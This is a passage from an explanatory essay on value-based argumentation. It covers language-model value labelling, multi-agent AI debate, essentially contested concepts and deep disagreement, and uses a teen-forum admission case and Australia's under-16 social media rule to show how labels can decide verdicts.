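To rank values, a designer also needs a value label for every argument, which a language model can supply. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled values automatically to compare human debates with AI debates. They took one human debate on each of 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions and generated matching debates with four general-purpose models and one specialised system.

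Speakers rarely name their values, so the labelling takes several steps. One program extracts the premises from each speech and pairs each premise with the claim the speaker's side defends. A second program scores each pair on Schwartz's ten basic values, averages several runs, and scales the scores to add up to 1. Li and colleagues then average these scores over a speech, a side and a whole debate.

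The AI debates covered slightly more values than the human debates, averaging 5.4 to 5.6 against 4.9, counting only values with at least 5% of the total. The difference was larger within single speeches. Li and colleagues used *entropy* to measure how widely a speech spreads its appeals. Entropy is zero when a speech appeals to only one value and rises as the appeals spread out. Human speeches averaged 1.25 and AI speeches 1.47 to 1.55. On the motion that love is a necessity for humanity, the human speakers appealed only to benevolence and universalism, while the specialised system also appealed to pleasure, conformity, achievement and security, among other values. The AI debaters also varied their mix of values less from one speech to the next.

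One hundred and twenty university debaters judged the debates without knowing who had produced them. They rated the values in GPT-5.4's debates as slightly clearer than those in the human debates (6.0 against 5.8 out of 7), but gave the human debates the highest marks for focus. In direct comparisons of focus, they chose the human debate 74% of the time. Li and colleagues do not treat more focus as better in itself, because a speech with more varied appeals may reflect more points of view.

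For value-based argumentation, however, this spread changes verdicts. If each argument may carry only one value, a program must discard most of the values in a diffuse argument. If each may carry several, an argument that appeals to every value can never lose under the Jiminy advisor's "democratic" rule, which uses the highest value, and can never win under its "elitist" rule, which uses the lowest. A model's writing style could therefore decide a case that the operator meant the ranking to decide.

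Labelling errors also matter more here, because a forum decision may depend on a single label. Compared with human labels, about 26% of the values that the program assigned were wrong, and it missed about 9% of those that people found. These error rates are acceptable for averages over 60 debates.

The list of values also limits which labels a program can assign. Neither "inclusion" nor "protection" is among Schwartz's ten. A program might label both A and R as benevolence, since each expresses care for a young person, and then no ranking of values could separate them. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses 48 values instead. The researchers began with more than 260 and had five annotators, three of them language models, judge which were moral. They kept those that at least four annotators classed as moral, then shortened the list by hand.

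### Argument among AI agents

When several AI agents act together, it may be hard to tell whose reasoning led to the result. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that such groups would be more accountable if they used methods from earlier research on multi-agent systems. These include explicit goals, messages with fixed meanings, shared norms, and formal negotiation and argumentation. In their example, agents with different expertise consider whether an elderly patient should have surgery. One agent may know of a new technique with fewer complications, and the others learn of it through the argument. Dignum and Dignum would begin with a conventional agent, whose goals people can inspect, and use language models only for specific tasks within it.

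Dignum and Dignum say this kind of argument works only if agents can link arguments causally and reason about support and refutation, which current AI agents are "notoriously weak" at. That description now seems too strong, because Kierans and colleagues' models did much better with clearer instructions. Han and colleagues' result supports their division of labour, since the formula used the graph better than a language model did.

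The surgery example depends on the agents knowing different things. If the forum runs three copies of one model and tells them to speak for the applicant, the parents and the operator, they may all overlook the same objection or agree too easily. Cooper and Velásquez had three agents debate on behalf of different stakeholders and vote on a compromise. With the prompt that required stakeholders and unknowns, the agents reached full consensus in 95% of a calibration set. A parent would want to know what the agent speaking for parents had conceded, and why. An explicit graph could record which argument defeated the parents' objection and which agent supplied it.

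An agent that accepts a user's framing may also accept another agent's, though De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not test this. If the applicant's agent opens by stating that the block works, the others may dispute other points but not that one. Their argument would be fully recorded and easy to audit, but it would not include G. To find G, the operator would need an agent that has access to the test results and is instructed to look for attacks on every factual claim.

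Even a full record shows only which agent supplied the deciding argument. A person still has to answer for the decision, most naturally the operator, who chose the models, the prompts and the list of values. Dignum and Dignum also ask who defines the norms in such a system and whose objectives it serves. If the agents debated those questions, their answers could still depend on the operator's choice of agents.

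## What happens when the values themselves are contested

Value-based argumentation allows people to disagree about whether protection ranks above inclusion, but assumes they mean the same thing by both words. Bench-Capon explicitly assumes that every party accepts each listed value as a good and that they dispute only the relative weights. But the passage from Perelman that inspired the theory also mentions disputes about "the meaning to be given to values" and about how to characterise the facts.

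A value is contested when people who reason competently and know the facts still dispute its meaning, scope or importance. The forum's operator will face such disputes. One moderator thinks protecting a teenager means keeping strangers away, while another thinks it means making sure somebody answers when the teenager asks for help at two in the morning. Both put protection first, but they would decide the application differently.

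### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie, in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), explained how such a dispute can go on forever without anyone being confused. He imagined a sport like skittles with no points, no referee and no end of season, in which the team that plays best are "the champions". One team works on speed, another on direction and a third on spin, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. All the teams learned the game from the same admired predecessors, but they disagree about which quality made those players great. The supporters share a concept, because they all use "the champions" to mean the team that plays best, but no general principle could settle which team that is.

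Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. "Protection" meets most of these conditions. His real examples were art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life".

| Condition | "Protection" on the forum |
|---|---|
| The concept praises an achievement. | Everyone approves of keeping a young person safe. |
| The achievement has several parts. | A safe teenager is safe from predators, self-harm, bad advice and isolation. |
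| People can rank the parts differently without absurdity. | The two moderators do. |
| The achievement changes with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. | New features bring new dangers and new kinds of help. |
| Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use. | They do once they start to argue. |
| All sides look back to an example whose authority they accept. | This is doubtful, because child protection has several traditions. |
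| Competition between the uses plausibly improves the achievement. | This is possible, if each side makes the other notice dangers it had missed. |

The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confusion in which people use one word for two things. Since "protection" may fail the sixth condition, a critic could say that the moderators are confused and that the designer should give them two labels, "safety from strangers" and "help in a crisis". Two labels are worth trying, but each moderator will probably then say that theirs is the one the forum owes a child, and they will disagree about which should take priority instead of what "protection" means.

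Gallie still saw a point in arguing about such concepts. A wavering supporter may watch another team and see more clearly something they had always admired in the original players. It is then rational for that supporter to switch, although the same performance only makes committed supporters "sit up and take notice". A moderator who has always equated protection with keeping strangers out might change in this way after reading about a teenager who was turned away and came to harm. The moderator would then give a different label to A, the argument for admission, even without finding a new attack on R, the argument for refusal.

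This causes trouble for software, which has to store a label before the next application arrives. As Gallie noted, a person's proper use of a contested concept in one situation does not reliably predict their next use of it, which may be equally proper. The meaning a designer picks also affects what gets built. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that designers who try to avoid manipulation will probably produce different systems if they start from different conceptions of it. Yet when Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

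### Deep disagreement

Some disputes are deeper than a disagreement about what a word means. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) starts with a couple planning their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue productively because they agree about the local roads, the traffic and how bad rotten fish is. They also share ways to settle questions of fact, as baseball fans do when they check a record book. The forum's dispute over S and G is of this kind, since moderators who disagree about whether the message block works can test it.

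A *deep disagreement* arises when background commitments clash. Fogelin's examples are abortion and racial quotas. Two people can agree on when a fetus has a heartbeat and brain waves, and on the sanctity of human life, but disagree about whether the fetus has the moral standing of a person. In the quota dispute, opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that one social group can have a claim against another. Both sides may accept all the history and statistics, and neither has to be biased or careless.

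Adding the hidden commitments to the graph may not settle the dispute. Fogelin considered this remedy and rejected it. A statement such as "the fetus is a person" rests on a whole system of mutually supporting beliefs, models and ways of acting, and the other side accepts little of it. The forum could face a similar problem. Some parents believe that a 15-year-old is in their care, so nobody may admit the child to a confidential forum without asking them. Others believe that a 15-year-old has an independent right to seek help. If the designer enters both beliefs, they attack each other. If the designer adds the reasons behind them, those will probably attack each other too, and the graph will grow without coming any closer to a verdict.

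Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement, but other philosophers dispute this. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, says the claim could mean either that framework principles by their nature make rational argument impossible or that the parties lack the common ground they would need. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that rational resolution is possible. Suspending judgement might count as a resolution for people who only have to decide what to believe, but if the forum suspended judgement, it would fall back on its default action.

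Karl Popper's answer is more useful to a designer. Fairclough's *Impossible conversations across radically different "frameworks"* explains Popper's view that people can have a fruitful discussion without shared premises, because each can look for consequences of the other's view that the other cannot accept. Someone could ask the first moderator whether protection requires turning away a suicidal 15-year-old who has nowhere else to go. If the moderator cannot accept that, the definition has to change. Popper did not promise that such discussions would end in agreement, but Fairclough adds that people can settle on a policy without agreeing about the truth. The paper takes one side in its own example, a dispute about sex and gender identity, so it offers little evidence that the other side would accept the settlement.

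Fogelin did not claim that deep disagreements are common, and the moderators may mostly disagree about ordinary questions, such as how often peer support prevents self-harm. A reviewer can't tell from the graph whether their disagreement is deep, because A and R would attack each other either way.

### Changing a label

Suppose G, the report of the failed tests, is on file, and someone speaking for the applicant argues that peer support prevents self-harm, so the reason to admit is protection. If the designer agrees and changes A's label from inclusion to protection, A and R serve the same value. A ranking can stop an attack only when the two arguments serve different values, so A and R now defeat each other for every audience. Each audience has two extensions, {G, A} and {G, R}, and no ranking can rule out either one.

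The other side can relabel too. A forum where strangers approach minors will drive young members away, so R can pass as an argument from inclusion. There are four combinations:

| Label of A | Label of R | Inclusion-first audience | Protection-first audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Protection | Admit | Refuse |
| Protection | Protection | No verdict | No verdict |
| Inclusion | Inclusion | No verdict | No verdict |
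| Protection | Inclusion | Refuse | Admit |

Between the first row and the last, both verdicts have reversed, although the facts, the attacks and the rankings are the same.

A designer might label A with both inclusion and protection. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* defines two ways to handle this. In the first, an attack fails if its target promotes some value that the audience prefers to every value of the attacker. The inclusion-first audience then admits the applicant. The protection-first audience, which would refuse if A were labelled only with inclusion, reaches no verdict. In the second, a program multiplies the degree to which an argument promotes each value by that value's importance and adds the results. If A promotes both values fully and R promotes only protection, A is stronger however little an audience cares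 about inclusion, so both audiences admit the applicant.

The same work tested which values people assign to arguments. Sixty-four students in Argentina read a version of the insulin case with a woman called Martina in Hal's place. Nearly all (94%) linked the objection about Carla's property to property alone. They disagreed about the argument that Martina may take the insulin if she replaces it. Bench-Capon labels it "property", but only one student chose property alone; 38% chose life alone, 31% chose both values and 30% chose neither.

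The format of the question also mattered. For the argument that someone too poor to pay need not replace the insulin, 11% of the first group chose life alone, and most gave no answer. In a second group of 62 students, who ticked cells in a table instead of picking from a list, 69% chose life alone. The students had no training in logic, and a survey cannot show which label is correct. But a designer who says that the labels represent what users value has to consider how users assign them, and these results suggest that the layout of a form could change a verdict.

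### Adding an argument

A dispute can also shift when somebody adds an argument. Let U be the argument that a refused applicant will go to an unmoderated site. It attacks R, and nobody has answered it. With A labelled inclusion, R labelled protection and G on file, the result depends on U's label:

| Label of U | Inclusion-first audience | Protection-first audience |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | {G, U, A} | {G, U, A} |
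| Inclusion | {G, U, A} | {G, U, R} |
| Truth | {G, U, A} | {G, U, A} |

If U serves protection, its attack on R succeeds for every audience. R is defeated, and because A has no other attacker, A becomes objectively acceptable. If U serves inclusion, on the grounds that the forum should not drive young people away, the protection-first audience still accepts U but ranks R's value higher, so the attack fails and the program refuses.

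Labelling U "truth" would let a guess override every ranking, since nobody knows what this applicant will do. U also relies on the moral assumption that the forum should take account of harm on other people's sites. There is also a case for the label, because U is a prediction about what a teenager will do.

Somebody who rejects that assumption can add V, the argument that the forum is not responsible for what happens elsewhere. Suppose that U promotes protection and that V attacks U on the basis of a third value, responsibility. The three values can be ranked in six ways, and the program refuses only when responsibility comes first, protection second and inclusion third. If protection outranks responsibility, V does not defeat U. If inclusion outranks protection, A defeats R whether or not U is defeated. Parents who rank protection first therefore get an admission, though they may have expected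 a refusal.

The result also depends on the missing arrow from R to U. When the danger of unmoderated sites appeared earlier as P, an argument for admission, R attacked it in return and the protection-first audience could not decide. Here the same danger appears as U, which R does not attack, and it settles the case. Whether there should be an arrow from R to U depends on whether danger on the forum is an answer to danger elsewhere, and the two moderators would probably disagree about that too.

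People supply arguments that a designer left out. When the researchers asked the second group of students whether an important argument was missing from the insulin debate, 19 of the 62 added an argument or a comment. In a live dispute, the side with more time and better writers will add more arguments.

### Moral judgements disguised as facts

Bench-Capon's rule that truth outranks every value is sensible as long as the statement is purely factual. "The block has failed in tests" also depends on someone's judgment about what counts as failure. If three messages in a thousand get through, one tester may record a failure and another a pass. If the tester records a pass, S stands and every audience admits the applicant, but if the tester records a failure, the protection-first audience refuses. The tester's threshold therefore decides how much danger is acceptable, and under Bench-Capon's rule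 no audience can overrule it.

"Harm" and "exposure" raise a similar problem. Suppose an adult who used to self-harm writes to the applicant about how they stopped. The forum may count this as exposure because it is contact from a stranger, but it is also the support the applicant came for. A program that counts such messages will produce a precise figure whether they are treated as exposure or as support.

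A strict rule can hide a judgement too. In an ASPIC+ encoding, a designer might write "minor → vulnerable" and "vulnerable ⇒ ¬admit". If the applicant's age is an axiom, nobody can argue that this 15-year-old is less vulnerable than most, although A can still rebut the refusal. The strict rule doesn't cover a suicidal 19-year-old, whom many people would call vulnerable. It is also debatable whether vulnerability is a reason to refuse, since it may be why the applicant needs the forum.

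The designer can fix some of this by separating the measurement from the judgement. "Three messages in a thousand got through" can be an axiom, but "Three in a thousand is too many for a minor" should be a defeasible rule that serves the value of protection, so that an audience can rank other values above protection and an objector can attack the rule. For "vulnerable", the designer could enter the applicant's age and circumstances as facts and make each step from them to a verdict defeasible. This takes more work and nobody will find every hidden judgement, but it is most worthwhile for statements labelled "truth".

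### A minimum age for social media accounts

A real dispute in Australia has the same features. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media services have had to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from creating or keeping accounts, as *CADE's eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* explains. The services include TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat. According to *The Straits Times' Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), concern about young people's physical and mental health lay behind the rule. Both sides can appeal to both values:

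| Value | For the minimum age | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Social media can damage children's health. | Children who evade the rule use it in secret, without adults to help them. |
| Inclusion | If nobody in a class has an account, nobody is left out for lacking one. | Isolated teenagers lose a place to find people like themselves. |

Suppose that each argument attacks both arguments on the other side. Protection-first and inclusion-first audiences then have the same two extensions, one with both arguments for the minimum age and one with both arguments against it. Ranking the values makes no difference because the two protection arguments defeat each other, as do the two inclusion arguments.

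The early evidence partly supports both sides. Three months after the rule began, a survey by the country's internet regulator, eSafety, found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with accounts had fallen from 52% to 42%. But more than eight in ten still used social media, most of them as often as before, and parents knew less about their habits, according to FBC News (2026). *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (Xinhua, 2026) reports similar results from a University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents. Over 85% of the under-16s continued to use restricted platforms, and 15% to 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account.

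Opponents can point to the fall in parents' awareness as a possible harm of the rule. Supporters can reply that the regulator blamed the platforms' weak age checks, so the remedy is to enforce the rule properly. *iTnews' Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government likened the rule to a minimum drinking age. The comparison has some force, because an age limit can be worth having even if many teenagers get round it. It is a weaker reply to concerns about inclusion, because lonely 15-year-olds are more likely to depend on social media than on alcohol to find people who understand them.

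Better evidence should narrow the dispute. *eSafety's Early days, early insights* (2026) states that its findings describe a single point in time and do not assess whether any platform has complied. The wider evaluation follows more than 4,000 children and families for two years. It may show whether evasion declines and whether isolated teenagers become lonelier, but it cannot show how much loneliness among some children is acceptable to improve the health of others.

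A programmer might also use the data to enter "the rule works" as a fact, but that requires choosing a measure of success, which means deciding what the rule is for. By December 2026, Meta had removed about 1.5 million accounts, which sounds like success, though one child may have had several. Account ownership fell, which is a more modest success, while the figures for use suggest failure. However, the rule concerns accounts, so a child who watches videos without one adds to the figures for use even though no platform has broken the rule.

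The age line rests on an unstated judgement, as "minor → vulnerable" does. *eSafety's Social Media Minimum Age evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that development and autonomy vary across childhood and adolescence, so some 15-year-olds must be readier for social media than some 16-year-olds. A defender can reply that a fixed age is easy to understand, and that assessing each child's maturity would require platforms to collect far more information. This is a respectable argument for a strict rule, but it concerns administration and privacy, and a program that stores only "under 16 → no account" would not record it.

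### Whether anyone has reason to accept the verdict

A program can satisfy the rationality postulates whether it admits every minor or refuses them all, so its consistency does not prove that a verdict is right. Bodanza similarly doubts that a purely formal treatment is enough when arguments promote different values.

An applicant may also ask why this operator should decide at all. A decision is *legitimate* if the people it affects have reason to accept it even when they think it is mistaken. No property of an extension gives an applicant such a reason. People who lose an election or a court case often have one, because they had a chance to be heard and can try again.

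The Australian rule has some claim to legitimacy that a configuration file lacks. Parliament passed it, and *EconoTimes' eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that legal challenges were due for hearings in November 2026. The regulator has published findings that embarrass the policy's supporters. Members of its youth council are helping to shape the research and interpret its findings, which matters because nobody under 16 can vote. But advising on how to evaluate a rule gives young people much less influence than helping to decide whether to have it.

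A private forum cannot copy a parliament, but its operator can explain the labels to members before using them, invite objections from young people as well as adults, and let somebody outside the company hear appeals. These steps would give a refused applicant better reasons to accept the decision than a proof that it follows from the file. They would help little if the operator had chosen only stakeholders who agreed with the company.

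### What defenders of the method can reply

A defender can point out that every way of deciding involves these choices. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) concludes that designers cannot avoid the normative choices embedded in such concepts. A moderator who reads applications alone also has to decide what protection means, and usually leaves no record of that decision. This is a good answer to the complaint that encoding brings moral judgement into a previously neutral decision, but a weaker answer to Gallie's point about changing circumstances. A moderator may rethink what protection means while reading a particular letter, whereas the program will apply the same label to thousands of applicants until somebody edits it.

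The graph can also show people where they disagree. Two moderators might argue about "protection" and then discover from the file that they accept the test results, rank the values alike and differ only over A's label. They can then discuss whether peer support prevents self-harm, which is partly a question of fact. This reply largely answers the worry about hidden judgements, as long as the judgement is in a label, an arrow or a rule that someone can inspect. It doesn't help with an argument that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't refute Fogelin, who doubted that surfacing the background commitments would resolve a deep disagreement. But people who are about to vote or look for a compromise may only need to know where they disagree.

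Another reply is that the method need not impose anyone's ranking, since a program can give a verdict for each audience. Bench-Capon stresses that in some cases people must rationally accept an argument however they rank the values. A defender can extend this idea to contested labels by varying them too. With G and U on file, let A and R each serve either protection or inclusion, and let U serve protection, inclusion or truth. With two audiences, there are 24 combinations:

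| Attacks between U and R | Admit | No verdict | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| U attacks R | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| U and R attack each other | 14 | 8 | 2 |

The first row would reassure an operator who feared that the whole decision depended on a label, because most labellings lead to admission once everyone accepts that U attacks R and goes unanswered. The second row shows how much of that agreement depended on one missing arrow. Some combinations are also far more reasonable than others, so the totals should not be read as votes. When nearly all the plausible combinations agree, the test answers the objection that a verdict may be an accident of labelling. Otherwise, the operator still has to pick one combination and justify it to the people who would have picked another.

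Finally, people can revise a graph. Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022), in *Argumentation*, propose argumentation as the logical foundation for AI that people can question and contest. They prefer good-enough solutions that adapt gracefully when they prove wrong over optimal ones that break when new information arrives. This approach suits contested values well. Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would treat rival uses of it as a lasting source of criticism of their own use, and keeping the losing arguments in the file makes that easier.

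Gallie also warned that people who learn that argument will never convert their opponents may stop arguing and try to get rid of them. On the forum, they might try to control the file of labels instead. The right to revise therefore supports the verdict's legitimacy only if the losing side can propose a change and get a reasoned answer from someone other than the winners.

Even a fair revision may come too late for the applicant whose case prompted it. When the operator changes a label or adds an argument, the program can rerun the old applications in seconds, and staff can write to anyone who was refused but would now be admitted.
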